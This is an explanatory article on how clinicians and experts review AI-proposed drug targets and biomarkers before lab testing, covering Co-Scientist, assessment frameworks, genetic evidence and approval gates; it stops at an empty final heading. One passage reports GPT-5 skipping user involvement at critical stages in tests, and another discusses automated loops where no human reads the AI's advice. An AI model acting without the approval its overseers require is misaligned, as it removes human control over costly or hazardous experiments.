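# Clinician Review of AI-Proposed Drug Targets and Biomarkers Before Experimental Validation

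## From an AI proposal to the first experiment

In clinician review of AI-proposed drug targets and biomarkers, doctors and other experts judge a program's suggestions before a laboratory spends time and money testing them. Someone has to choose which suggestions to test because programs can produce them much faster than laboratories can test them. Within days, a program can rank thousands of human genes by their likely role in a disease. Testing just one of those genes in living cells takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years.

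A candidate is a target, a biomarker or a drug-disease pairing that an AI system has proposed but no experiment has yet confirmed. Experimental validation means testing the candidate in cells, tissue, animals or a new group of patients, rather than running further computations on it.

### Targets, biomarkers and repurposed drugs

A drug target is a molecule in the body, usually a protein, whose activity a drug changes to treat a disease. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol by blocking their target, HMG-CoA reductase, an enzyme the liver needs to make cholesterol. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that develops drugs with AI, puts the number of plausible drug targets at about 4,500 and the number of distinct targets of all approved drugs at 716. Other counts of approved targets exceed 860, but by any of these counts, most of the plausible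 targets remain unused.

A biomarker is a measured characteristic that indicates a normal process, a disease or a response to treatment. Blood cholesterol, for example, indicates a person's risk of heart disease. Scans, tissue slides and blood pressure readings can also supply biomarkers. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), as reproduced by ACRP, an association of clinical research professionals, excludes assessments of how a person feels, functions or survives. A biomarker need not cause the disease it indicates. A protein may rise in patients' blood merely because a damaged organ leaks it, and a drug that removed the protein would not treat the disease. Finding an excellent biomarker therefore does not by itself identify a drug target. The first experiment also differs, because researchers usually check a biomarker by measuring it in new patients.

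Drug repurposing means using an existing drug for a disease it was not approved to treat. For example, sildenafil's developers meant it for high blood pressure and angina, and doctors now prescribe it for erectile dysfunction.

People often present evidence about drug repurposing as evidence about drug targets. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses, and they use liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) as their example of finding new targets. The laboratory study behind that example, however, is titled *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*. Both descriptions are partly accurate, because the system first named proteins that control which genes a cell reads, and then named drugs that act on those proteins. But the laboratory tested the drugs on small lab-grown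 pieces of liver tissue, and a drug can act on several proteins at once, so a good result for the drug is weaker evidence for the target. A repurposed drug also has years of safety data from patients, which a new target lacks, so a success rate for repurposing is a poor guide to how new targets would fare. Gottweis and colleagues also use the term "repurposing" loosely, since their repurposing candidates for leukaemia include KIRA6, a research compound that no regulator has approved for any disease.

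### How machines propose candidates

Many target-finding programs rank genes. For each gene, the program collects measurements such as how active the gene is in diseased and healthy tissue, whether inherited variants of it are associated with the disease, and which other proteins its product binds. It then learns what distinguishes the genes that existing drugs act on, and scores the rest by their resemblance to those genes. This works only to the extent that good new targets resemble old ones. More than half of the targets of approved drugs belong to four protein families, and a program trained on them will tend to favour those families.

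Other programs look for patterns in the tissue itself. *TargetAgent* (Cottrell and Wei, 2026) started from a public map of gene activity in the frontal brain tissue of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. Its mathematical models identified regions where diseased tissue had no healthy counterpart, groups of genes whose activity moved together with the disease, and the genes that each group's structure most depended on. Agents (language models with separate instructions and tools) then read those results alongside the literature, and one agent audited the others' claims. The system proposed 29 candidate targets, specified for each whether a drug should increase or decrease its activity, and flagged 20 genes that nobody had reported as relevant to Alzheimer's. The data came from nine tissue sections, no experiment has tested the 29 targets, and Cottrell and Wei call the results hypothesis-generating.

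A second approach searches a knowledge graph, which stores genes, proteins, diseases and drugs as points and the known relations between them as links. To find a repurposing candidate, a program looks for a drug whose targets lie close to the genes involved in the disease. *Conversational Multi-Agentic Network-Driven Disease Module Identification and Drug Repurposing Prediction With ChatDRex* describes a version that anyone can query in plain language. A planning agent splits up the request, and specialised agents pass the pieces to established databases and tools. This limits the language model's opportunity to invent facts. A weakness of knowledge graphs is that they contain what people have already studied, so a neglected gene has few links and is hard to find.

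Language-model agents can combine these methods with literature searches. *The next paradigm in bioinformatics* describes how this would work for spinal muscular atrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. One agent searches published papers for genes that modify the disease, another retrieves gene-activity data from patients, and the system compares the resulting disease signature with drug databases.

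### Inside Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist is the best documented of the agent systems. A scientist enters a research goal and any constraints, and a Supervisor agent divides the work among six kinds of specialised agent. In the published work, all of them ran on Gemini 2.0, which Google has since replaced.

The Generation agent searches the web, reads papers and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among experts. The Reflection agent then reviews these hypotheses as a peer reviewer would, starting with a quick check, without web access, that discards obviously flawed ideas. The remaining hypotheses get a full review against the literature, then a slower review that breaks each one into its assumptions and examines them separately. Gottweis and colleagues tested each part's contribution and found that giving the Reflection agent search tools prevented the system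 from inventing hypotheses that looked novel but were implausible.

The Ranking agent then runs a tournament. It sets two hypotheses against each other, simulates a debate about them and declares a winner. Leading hypotheses get debates of several turns, while those lower down get a single-turn comparison. Each hypothesis enters with an Elo rating of 1,200, on the scale that chess players use. In the standard Elo formula, a hypothesis with rating A should beat one with rating B in a fraction

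1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

of their matches, so a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. After each match the winner gains points and the loser drops them, and an unexpected result moves the ratings further than an expected one.

Three more agents work on the tournament's results. The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, which removes duplicates and helps to pair similar ones for comparison. The Evolution agent rewrites the top-ranked hypotheses by combining them, simplifying them or filling gaps in their reasoning. The Meta-review agent looks for recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. The underlying model does not change, so all the improvement within a run comes from text that the agents pass to one another.

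Across 203 research goals, the ratings of the best hypotheses rose steadily as the system used more computing time. This is limited evidence that the hypotheses improved, because an Elo rating reflects how often a language model ranked one hypothesis above another. The same model also generated the hypotheses, so an error that the agents share could survive every round. Human experts' preferences seemed to agree with the ratings, but only on 11 goals, which Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge are too few for a reliable conclusion.

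By default, hypotheses must fit the stated goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe. "Safe" here means that the output should not enable harmful or unethical research. The default criteria do not cover whether the drug would hurt the patient, or clinical relevance, meaning whether the candidate would change anyone's care if it proved correct. Users can add these criteria, as a clinician might, but they have to think of doing so. This now applies to more people, because Google DeepMind (2026) opened the system to individual researchers in May through a tool called Hypothesis Generation.

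### The route from a ranked list to a patient

After computation and expert review, a candidate goes through tests that grow slower and more expensive. The figures below are rules of thumb, accurate only to an order of magnitude.

| Stage | What people learn | Rough duration | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Which candidates fit the existing data | Hours to days | Up to thousands of dollars |
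| Expert review | Whether the idea makes biological and medical sense | Hours to weeks | The experts' time |
| Cell experiment | Whether the expected effect occurs in a dish | Weeks to months | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars |
| Animal experiment | Whether it occurs in a whole body, and at what harm | Months to a few years | Up to several million dollars |
| Clinical trials | Whether patients benefit | Several years | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars |

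Cottrell and Wei put the whole journey to an approved drug at upwards of a decade and over a billion dollars.

TNIK, a protein that Insilico proposed as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring with no known cause), has progressed further than most such proposals. Insilico's program PandaOmics ranked TNIK highly from molecular data and published text. Because no suitable drug existed, a second program, Chemistry42, helped to design one, now called rentosertib. A new target nearly always needs this extra chemistry, which repurposing an existing drug avoids. The project took about 18 months to reach a preclinical candidate, a molecule that has done well enough in the laboratory for a company to prepare it for human trials. Rentosertib has since completed a phase IIa trial, an early and usually small test in patients. According to the company, the drug had a favourable safety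 profile, and patients' forced vital capacity (the volume of air they can breathe out) improved more at higher doses. These are a developer's statements about its own product, and an early trial cannot settle whether the drug works. In its account, Insilico also goes straight from the ranking to the design of the molecule, without saying who judged TNIK worth pursuing or on what grounds.

The main reason for expert review is that it is cheap and comes before the expensive stages, but it cannot replace them. Gottweis and colleagues warn that a hypothesis can satisfy oncologists and succeed in cells but still fail in patients because the body absorbs or clears the drug in an unhelpful way, the drug acts on other molecules, or the trial enrols the wrong people.

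### Who the reviewers are

Expert reviewers have very different training. A practising physician knows what current treatment achieves, which outcomes patients care about and what a frail patient can tolerate. A biologist can better judge whether the proposed mechanism is credible and whether the experiments behind it were sound. Medicinal chemists judge whether anyone could make a molecule that reaches the target and acts on it selectively. Toxicologists ask what the target does in healthy organs, since on-target toxicity (harm from acting on the intended target itself) will remain however good the molecule is. Physician-scientists, who treat patients and also run laboratories, can do part of the physician's and biologist's work, but few are also chemists.

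The Co-Scientist paper uses the word "experts" for two different groups. Oncologists reviewed its leukaemia drugs, while postdoctoral researchers and faculty members with doctorates in the life sciences wrote and judged its general research goals. The job title matters because approval from the second group is no evidence that a doctor would want the treatment.

Gottweis and colleagues report that Co-Scientist proposed binimetinib, a melanoma drug, for acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. An earlier phase II trial had found limited benefit from the drug alone in heavily pretreated patients whose cancers carried RAS mutations. Co-Scientist instead proposed it as a first treatment for newly diagnosed patients. In a further analysis later in the paper, however, the system recommended it for frail, heavily pretreated patients, on the ground that it avoids dangerous interactions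 with common antifungal medicines. A biologist could find the mechanism sound in both cases, but a doctor who treats leukaemia would want to know which patients the proposal is for, and why frail, heavily pretreated patients should do better than those in the earlier trial.

The manufacturer of cerivastatin, a statin on the same list, withdrew it from sale in 2001 after patients died of muscle breakdown. That history does not rule the drug out for a lethal cancer, but it removes much of the usual advantage of repurposing, and many physicians would recall it at once. Specialists may also remember unpublished failures that further computing would not reveal, because Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers and has little access to negative results.

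### Advice, selection and approval

Reviewers can also have quite different amounts of power. In the weakest role, they rate or criticise candidates, but the research team is free to ignore their advice. A scientist who types comments into Co-Scientist has this advisory role, as does a panel that scores hypotheses for a publication.

In selection, reviewers choose which candidates from a list go to the laboratory. For Co-Scientist, the oncologists received the system's 30 top-ranked leukaemia candidates and picked five for cell experiments. The results depend on both the system's ranking and the oncologists' judgement. They cannot show whether the oncologists chose well, because the experiments did not include the other 25 candidates. Experts also selected the candidates in a test that Gottweis and colleagues present as autonomous. The system drew up a second list without human feedback,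 but experts then reviewed it and chose the three compounds to test.

An approval gate is a rule that an experiment may start only after a named person or panel has approved the candidate. Selection can be informal, and a laboratory that disagrees with the reviewers can go ahead anyway, whereas under a gate it would be breaking a rule that somebody is supposed to enforce.

Published descriptions tend to blur these roles. Nature Asia reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin, a similar research system, both say a scientist would always be in the loop, which could describe either an adviser or someone with a veto. *A Framework for Autonomous AI-Driven Drug Discovery* calls subject experts the "final arbiters" of the evidence its agents assemble. That sounds stronger, but experts can judge evidence without controlling access to a laboratory. By contrast, *From AI for Science to Agentic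 Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists Co-Scientist among systems that can run the entire cycle of discovery with minimal human intervention, though in the leukaemia work people chose the drugs and experts guided the experiments.

The difference will matter more if laboratories automate the steps between proposal and experiment. Insilico describes a future in which AI nominates targets, robots run the experiments and the results go back into the models, and Gottweis and colleagues foresee something similar for Co-Scientist. In such a loop, the program can select what to test using its own ranking, and nobody has to read its advice. A human decision would come before the experiment only if someone had built the system to require one.

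## Criteria for clinical relevance and biological plausibility

A reviewer has to judge both a candidate's clinical relevance and its biological plausibility, which is whether known biology offers a credible mechanism for how it could work. A candidate can do well on one and badly on the other. Another way to suppress stomach acid would be highly plausible but have little clinical relevance, because doctors already have cheap drugs that do this well. A proposed cure for pancreatic cancer would matter enormously even if nobody could explain how it might work.

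Drug companies and academic groups have written several sets of criteria for judging clinical relevance and biological plausibility. Most are older than current AI systems but still apply, because a target's effect on patients does not depend on whether a person or a program proposed it.

### Frameworks for judging a target

The best-known criteria come from AstraZeneca, which reviewed its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010 to find out why so many had failed. According to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018), the company settled on five factors: the right target, right tissue, right safety, right patient and right commercial potential.

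Suppose a program proposes an enzyme as a target for Alzheimer's disease because its gene is unusually active in patients' brains. For "right target", a reviewer asks whether the enzyme drives the disease or only changes in response to it. For "right tissue", the reviewer asks whether enough of a drug could reach the brain, since the blood-brain barrier keeps many molecules out. For "right safety", the reviewer looks up what the enzyme does in the heart, liver and other healthy organs. A neurologist is most useful for "right patient". Alzheimer's develops for many years before anyone notices symptoms, so a drug that blocks an early step might do nothing for people who already have dementia.

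"Right commercial potential" overlaps with clinical relevance, because a drug that is no better than existing treatment will neither sell nor help anyone. But for diseases that are rare or mainly affect poor people, a target can be highly relevant clinically and have almost no commercial potential.

BioCentury reports that 19% of AstraZeneca's drug candidates got through phase III in 2012–2016, compared with 4% in 2005–2010. This is weak evidence for the 5R framework itself, because AstraZeneca overhauled its whole research strategy at the same time, there was no comparison group, and some recovery was likely anyway after an unusually bad period. BioCentury's *AZ turns in a report card for its 5R framework* (2018) adds that the data cover well-established targets, so they are little guide to how well the framework works for novel biology.

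AstraZeneca wrote its criteria for its own projects. The German research ministry funded a working group, GOT-IT, to make recommendations for academic laboratories, where much target research begins. *Improving target assessment in biomedical research* (Emmerich, Martinez Gamboa and colleagues, 2020) presents these recommendations, which consist of guiding questions in five blocks. *Contemporary Molecular Analyses of Malignant Tumors for Precision Treatment* lists the blocks as the link between target and disease, safety, microbial targets, strategic issues and technical feasibility. The microbial block applies only when the target belongs to a microbe, such as a bacterium or virus. The strategic block includes both clinical need and commercial potential. Technical feasibility covers whether a drug could act on the target, whether a laboratory could build a test to measure the effect, and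 whether a biomarker exists to follow it in patients.

Researchers can work through the blocks in whatever order suits the project. An online tool from GOT-IT uses their answers to find the project's weak points, so the team can fund work on those first. The Berlin Institute of Health's *When does it make sense to develop a new therapeutic agent* suggests that funders and journal editors could apply the same criteria.

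The most recent list of criteria comes from *Target identification and assessment in the era of AI*, a review by Pun and colleagues published in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* in 2026. Insilico Medicine, which developed rentosertib and has a stake in the subject, announced the review as its own publication. The company summarises the criteria as a therapeutic hypothesis (how acting on the target would affect the disease), druggability and safety, commercial tractability, and the target's value in combination with other treatments. Under commercial tractability, a company weighs a new target, which could yield the first drug of its kind, against an established one that carries less risk.

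According to Foley & Lardner's *Patent analysis is increasingly shaping AI-driven target and drug candidate selection*, the review also includes patentability and competitor analysis in target assessment, before any experiment. Poor patent prospects or strong competition are sensible reasons for a company not to fund an experiment, but they are not evidence that the idea is wrong. An old drug that nobody can patent for a new use might be excellent for patients. Reviewers should therefore record commercial and medical objections separately, so that a charity or public funder can see why an idea was rejected.

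Programs can now score many of these criteria. *Standigm ASK™* describes one company's target-finding platform, which rates targets on biological relevance, disease causality, druggability, toxicity and novelty, then combines the ratings into one global score. Depending on the formula, a combined score can let high novelty make up for high toxicity, which few physicians would accept. *EMBL's European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) in 2024* describes how Open Targets, a consortium of public institutes and drug companies, displays its ratings for clinical precedent, tractability, available research tools and safety separately. Separate ratings are more useful to a reviewer checking whether a candidate has a single fatal flaw.

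Even detailed criteria require judgement. *Next‐generation Alzheimer's therapeutics* describes a target centre where reviewers who find that an earlier drug failed against a target ask whether the target was wrong, the drug was poor, or the trial used unsuitable models and biomarkers. Only the first counts against the target. Training helps people apply criteria consistently. *Optimized GENE TARGET framework characterizes barriers to therapeutic development* reports that, after practice, raters using a framework for inherited disorders of brain development reached substantial agreement on most items, although raters can agree and still be wrong. Reviewers also write criteria for specific cases, as the oncologists in the Co-Scientist study did when they excluded some of its leukaemia drugs.

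### Judging a biomarker by its use

When the candidate is a biomarker, the reviewer first needs to know its intended use. The FDA-NIH BEST glossary has seven biomarker categories.

| Category | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility or risk | Who may develop the disease? | Inherited BRCA1 variants and breast cancer |
| Diagnostic | Who has it now? | Glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c) for diabetes |
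| Monitoring | How is it changing? | Repeated virus counts in HIV |
| Prognostic | How is a patient's illness likely to progress? | Tumour grade in prostate cancer |
| Predictive | Who will respond to a particular treatment? | HER2 and the breast cancer drug trastuzumab |
| Pharmacodynamic or response | Has the treatment had a biological effect? | LDL cholesterol after starting a statin |
| Safety | Is the treatment causing harm? | Liver enzymes in the blood |

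People often confuse prognostic and predictive biomarkers. If patients with a high level of some protein live longer after taking a drug, the protein may be predictive, identifying who benefits from the drug, or prognostic, identifying patients whose disease was milder all along. Telling these apart requires data from similar patients who did not take the drug. A model trained only on data from treated patients cannot make this distinction, however large its dataset, and a clinician should notice this before anyone pays for a follow-up study.

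A context of use is a short statement of a biomarker's category and intended role, such as "a diagnostic biomarker to identify early pancreatic cancer in people with newly diagnosed diabetes". Regulators want one before they will rely on a biomarker in drug development, because the same test can be good in one setting and useless in another. For example, suppose a test detects 90% of people with a disease and correctly clears 90% of people without it. In a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the disease, about 79% of positive results are correct. In the general population, where perhaps 1% have it, only about 8% are correct, even though the accuracy reported by the program that proposed the biomarker may be identical in both cases.

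The reviewer can then consider the evidence at three levels. Analytical validity means that the test measures the substance accurately and consistently. Clinical validity means that the result corresponds to the patient's condition or later outcome. Clinical utility means that using the test leaves patients better off, which is much harder to show. For example, laboratories can reliably measure CA-125, a blood protein that often rises in ovarian cancer. But a UK trial with about 200,000 participants found that yearly CA-125 screening detected more cancers at an early stage without reducing deaths from the disease.

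A newly proposed biomarker will rarely have evidence of utility, and demanding it before the first experiment would be unreasonable. The reviewer can still ask which clinical decision the test result would change. If a doctor would give the same treatment whether the result was high or low, even a very accurate biomarker has little clinical relevance.

### Questions about biological plausibility

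"Is this plausible?" is too vague a question to be much use, and a fluent explanation from a language model can easily persuade a reviewer to say yes. It helps to split it into narrower questions.

The reviewer should check that the target is present wherever a drug could alter the course of the disease, which is not always where the damage is. Statins, for example, act mainly in the liver but prevent disease in the arteries. Programs often infer a molecule's presence from gene activity, which is an imperfect guide to the amount of protein. Gene activity measured in a tissue also depends on its mix of cells. Inflamed tissue fills with immune cells, so immune genes will look more active there even if no individual cell has changed its behaviour.

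Finding a molecule in the relevant tissue shows only an association with the disease. To test whether changing the molecule changes the disease, researchers can switch off its gene in cells or animals, try an existing drug that acts on it, or study people who inherited an unusual version. Russell notes in *Target validation in the age of AI* that machine learning ranks proteins by the weight of evidence but cannot prove that acting on one would alter a patient's illness.

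It is easy to get backwards whether a drug should increase or decrease a target's activity, because disease can also raise levels of molecules that protect the body. Natriuretic peptides, which help the body shed salt and relax blood vessels, rise in heart failure. A program that treated every raised protein as harmful would suggest blocking them, yet sacubitril, a successful heart failure drug, works partly by slowing their breakdown. TargetAgent, the Alzheimer's system described earlier, at least specifies a direction for each of its 29 targets, which a reviewer can check.

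One criterion is whether the molecule causes the disease or results from it. Tissue from people who are already ill usually cannot settle this, because the illness has been altering the tissue for years. Animal experiments can show cause, but only in an animal, and often in an artificial version of the disease. These limits are the main reason human genetic evidence carries so much weight.

### Human genetic evidence

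People inherit their genetic variants at conception, usually decades before they fall ill, and the disease does not change those variants. So if people with a variant that weakens a certain protein get less heart disease, the disease cannot be the reason they carry the variant. A child also inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene almost at random. Carriers and non-carriers of a variant therefore tend to be similar in other respects, rather like the two groups in a randomised trial, and comparing them already provides evidence from humans.

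Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, tested whether this translates into better odds for drugs. From a commercial database they took 29,476 pairings of a target with a disease, all from drug programmes added since 2000. Separately, they collected 81,939 pairings of a gene with a trait from genetic studies. They counted a drug programme as genetically supported if the same gene appeared in both lists and the names of the disease and the trait scored at least 0.8 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. This gave 2,166 supported pairs, or 7.3% of the total. They then calculated the relative success:

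RS = (X_G / N_G) / (X_U / N_U)

Here N_G is the number of supported programmes that entered phase I, and X_G is the number of those that reached the market. X_U and N_U are the same counts for unsupported programmes. By this measure, supported programmes were 2.6 times as likely to succeed. Most of the advantage appeared in phases II and III, which test whether a drug works. That makes sense if genetics helps predict efficacy. *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* attributes about half of all drug failures to lack of efficacy.

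The strength of the genetic evidence mattered too. Relative success reached 3.7 for diseases caused by a fault in a single gene, where there is little doubt about which gene is responsible. It exceeded 3 for blood, metabolic, respiratory and hormonal diseases, but The Codon's *Does genetic evidence really increase drug success by 2-3×?* points out that the data for skin, eye and musculoskeletal disease were compatible with no benefit. The size of a variant's effect on disease risk made no clear difference. Even when a variant alters a protein only slightly, a drug can alter it a lot.

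A ratio of 2.6 would raise a 10% chance of approval to 26%, so most programmes would still fail. The odds are far worse for a gene picked straight from a genetic study, and an AI system's output is closer to that case. In Minikel and colleagues' example of type 2 diabetes, marketed drugs targeted 4 of the 19 genes (21%) in which single faults cause diabetes or a related condition, but 2 of the 645 genes (0.31%) that recent large studies had newly associated with the disease. Genes in either group can be described as having genetic support, so a reviewer has to ask what kind of support a proposed target has.

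Later work has broadly upheld the result. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* (Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from Open Targets and its partner companies, analysed 100,526 genetic studies and found a relative success of 2.76. Compared with targets without genetic support, the odds of approval were 6 times higher when a variant changed the protein itself and 3.1 times higher when it did not. Genes associated with many unrelated diseases were more common among targets whose trials had stopped for safety reasons. Targets with a protein-changing variant and links to two to five areas of medicine did best, with a relative success of 4.8. But the researchers chose that combination after looking at the same record of approvals, so the figure needs to be tested on new drugs before anyone relies on it.

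In *ct-validation*, Kostiuk, Igumnov and colleagues (2026), of the biotechnology company Gero, rebuilt the original analysis with different disease codes and got a ratio of 2.63. They got 2.92 using one carefully curated public source of trial data, but only 1.52 when they pooled several public sources. The ratio fell partly because pooling raised the overall share of successes from 14% to 36%, which leaves less room for a large ratio. The direction of the effect therefore looks solid, but its size depends a good deal on which list of trials one uses.

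The Codon, a blog whose writer favours genetic evidence, found many errors in the underlying data. The matching rule treated melanoma and a tumour of the adrenal gland as similar enough to count as a match, but not a heart attack and acute coronary syndrome, which cardiologists regard as overlapping diagnoses. The analysis also ignored the direction of effect, so it could count a gene as supporting a drug that acted in the wrong direction. A reader replied that such random errors would hide a real effect rather than create one. This seems right for most of the errors, and it suggests that good genetic evidence with a matching direction may improve a drug's chance of success by more than a factor of 2.6.

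A more serious problem is that, in most cases, researchers discovered the genetic support after the drug programme had begun, sometimes after the drug was already on sale. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* concludes that the benefit of choosing targets by genetics in advance remains unclear. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) did find that support from single-gene diseases predicted later successes. Evidence from a variant that merely lies near a gene is weaker and much more common, and even identifying the right gene from it is hard. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* compared predictions with trial outcomes for 445 diseases and found that Open Targets' machine-learning score was no better at picking future approved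 targets than choosing the nearest gene.

### PCSK9 and HDL cholesterol

Two proposals for preventing heart disease show how to apply the questions. The first is to block PCSK9, a protein that destroys the receptors the liver uses to remove LDL cholesterol from the blood. The second is to raise HDL cholesterol.

PCSK9 easily meets these criteria. It is made in the liver, where LDL receptors remove most LDL from the blood. In 2003, researchers found French families in whom an overactive version caused very high cholesterol and early heart disease. In a later American study, Black participants with a variant that disabled one copy of the gene had 28% less LDL cholesterol and 88% less coronary heart disease than those without it. These findings answer the questions about change, direction and cause, because disease risk rose and fell with PCSK9 activity. Doctors also found healthy people with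 almost no working PCSK9, which was reassuring about on-target toxicity.

The drugs worked, and American regulators approved the first in 2015, but the benefit was smaller than the genetic evidence had suggested. In a trial of about 27,500 patients, evolocumab lowered LDL cholesterol by 59% but reduced heart attacks, strokes and related events by only 15% over roughly two years. The people with the variants had had low cholesterol since birth, whereas the trial's patients already had diseased arteries. Clinicians should therefore treat genetics as a good guide to whether a drug will work and in which direction, but not to how much a 65-year-old will benefit.

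HDL cholesterol looked like a promising drug target. Large studies had shown for decades that people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. The mechanism was plausible, since HDL particles carry cholesterol away from artery walls, and mice engineered to make more HDL developed less arterial disease. But the human studies did not establish that low HDL causes heart attacks, because people with low HDL are also more likely to smoke, be overweight and have diabetes, any of which could explain their heart attacks.

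Pfizer's torcetrapib raised HDL by about 72% in a trial of some 15,000 patients. The company stopped the trial in 2006 because 93 patients on the drug had died, against 59 in the comparison group. Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, so its failure did not show whether raising HDL could prevent heart attacks. Roche's dalcetrapib raised HDL by around 30% and had much less effect on blood pressure, but it did not prevent heart attacks either.

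Genetics then supplied the missing answer. The method, Mendelian randomisation, uses an inherited variant as a natural experiment on whatever the variant changes. In its simplest form, the estimated effect of a biomarker on a disease is

effect of the variant on the disease / effect of the variant on the biomarker

In 2012, Benjamin Voight and colleagues studied a variant that raises HDL with little effect on other blood fats. If HDL were as protective as the older studies implied, carriers should have had about 13% fewer heart attacks. They had essentially the same rate as non-carriers, so the estimated effect of HDL on heart attacks was close to zero.

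HDL cholesterol is still a good biomarker for estimating a person's risk, and doctors still use it that way. The mistake was to change its context of use, treating it as a surrogate for the benefit of a treatment without new evidence. AI systems that look for patterns in patient data will produce many candidates like HDL, with strong associations and a plausible explanation, and a reviewer who checks only whether the explanation is plausible will approve them.

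PCSK9 also has unusually clear evidence. Many good targets will have patchier evidence, and automated checks can miss even the support for PCSK9. The Codon notes that the data of Minikel and colleagues list PCSK9 as unsupported for acute coronary syndrome because the disease names did not match closely enough.

### Does plausibility penalise novelty?

Plausibility depends on what biologists already know, so a reviewer who insists on it may reject the novel proposals that make an AI system useful. Falaguera, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal trends in evidence supporting novel drug target discovery*, dated 28 million pieces of evidence about targets and diseases. They found that text mining had produced a surge of associations between genes and diseases but hardly any increase in the number of different genes, partly because scientists keep writing about the genes they know. A reviewer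 who searches the literature for support therefore encounters the same bias towards well-studied genes that affects knowledge graphs.

Falaguera and colleagues also examined 433 targets that were new when regulators first approved a drug against them. Until about 2015, the biggest jump in supporting evidence typically came after approval. The companies may have had unpublished data, but an outside reviewer who demanded strong public evidence before approval would probably have rejected many of these targets.

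Requiring genetic evidence can likewise exclude good targets. The GLP-1 receptor is the target of semaglutide and other very successful drugs for diabetes and obesity. In the analysis by Tsepilov and colleagues, its only genetic support came from modest associations in a study of American veterans, which began recruiting several years after the first drug of this type went on sale in 2005. Genetic studies can also miss genes so essential that people with damaging variants rarely survive to take part. Other genes have been missed because studies lacked diverse participants. Of the disease-associated genes that Tsepilov and colleagues counted, 30% were first identified outside studies whose participants were almost all non-Finnish Europeans.

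A target can be plausible without being familiar. Most modern genetic studies scan the whole genome regardless of what has been published about a gene, so they can support an obscure target as readily as a famous one. Reviewers could insist on genetic support and still have many novel candidates, since Minikel and colleagues estimate that drug developers have taken only 1.1% of genetically supported gene-disease pairs into clinical trials. HDL was a very familiar biomarker, yet raising it with drugs did not reliably prevent cardiovascular events. Familiarity may not add much even when a target has genetic support. Among genetically supported pairs, Tsepilov and colleagues found no significant extra advantage for targets that already had an approved drug for another disease.

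This reply is good but incomplete, because it does not help a future target that, like the GLP-1 receptor, is proposed without strong genetic support. Reviewers could help such targets by distinguishing missing evidence from contrary evidence. A checklist that gives zero points for both scores an unstudied gene as if experiments had ruled it out. If nobody has studied the gene, the sensible response is often a cheap experiment on the most important unknown, such as switching the gene off in the relevant human cells. But if the proposal is to block a protein, and people who naturally lack it get the disease more often, the reviewer has a good reason to say no.

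## How an approval gate works and what its errors cost

AI systems do not reliably stop to ask for a person's approval. The developers of *SynthCraft*, a program that generates artificial patient data, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same tools as their program and compared the two in three tests. GPT-5 did not involve the user at critical stages in any of them. Approval matters more once a program controls equipment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a false statement is undesirable, but a wrong command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a safety hazard.

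### From the first filter to the result

A complete gate has seven steps: an automated filter, an evidence file, independent scoring, discussion, a recorded verdict, release of the experiment, and feedback of the result. None of the systems described below has all seven.

Suppose a program has ranked 2,000 genes as possible targets for a kidney disease. Software first removes genes that fail simple tests, for example because kidney cells do not make the protein they encode, or because the association with the disease disappears in a second group of patients. This saves the reviewers' time, but nobody will notice if the software removes a good candidate, so a cautious team will also send the reviewers a few of the discarded genes, picked at random, to check the filter.

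The reviewers then get an evidence file on each remaining gene. The file should contain the program's claims, the evidence for and against them, earlier attempts to make a drug against the same protein, and the proposed experiment with its cost. A language model can write fluently whether or not its claims are sound, so restricting what it may claim helps. In TargetAgent, the Alzheimer's system, Cottrell and Wei require every claim to name either a quantity that the mathematical models computed or a verified publication. An agent claiming that the disease has altered a brain region must cite, for example, the region's unmatched mass, which is the amount of tissue for which the model found no counterpart in the other sample. A critic agent rules on each claim, and the system then applies a stated rule to decide which candidates to propose.

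A reviewer who doubts a conclusion can therefore go straight to the number behind it, though that number may still be misleading. Two tissue samples can look unmatched because technicians processed them differently, and TargetAgent has a separate agent to look for such differences. A cited publication may also be real but not support the sentence that cites it.

Each reviewer scores the file alone because people who hear a senior colleague's opinion first tend to shift towards it, and three scores may then contain little more information than one. The reviewers then discuss the file and should concentrate on candidates whose scores differ widely. For example, a kidney specialist might have marked a gene down because an earlier drug against the same protein raised blood pressure, while a biologist who didn't know about that drug scored only the mechanism.

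Reviewers can approve a proposal, reject it or ask for more evidence. Asking for more evidence suits a gene that nobody has studied. Reviewers should say which evidence they want and roughly what it would cost, because otherwise the request amounts to a rejection that nobody has to justify. The record should show who decided, on which version of the file, and why. *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* recommends logging tool versions, input data, outputs and manual overrides so that others can reproduce what the system did. It also says that human oversight depends less on whether people are present than on whether their contribution is visible.

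The experiment starts only if the person or software controlling the equipment finds a matching approval. Approvals have to be specific, so permission to switch a gene off in kidney cells should not cover giving mice a drug that targets it. The result then goes back to the program and the reviewers, who learn which of the candidates they approved did not work (false passes). They learn about their false rejections only if the laboratory also tests some of the candidates they turned down.

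Researchers have studied these steps much less than they have studied the AI's accuracy. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical AI agents and found that researchers assess clinician oversight less consistently than task performance.

### The automated checks in CoDaS

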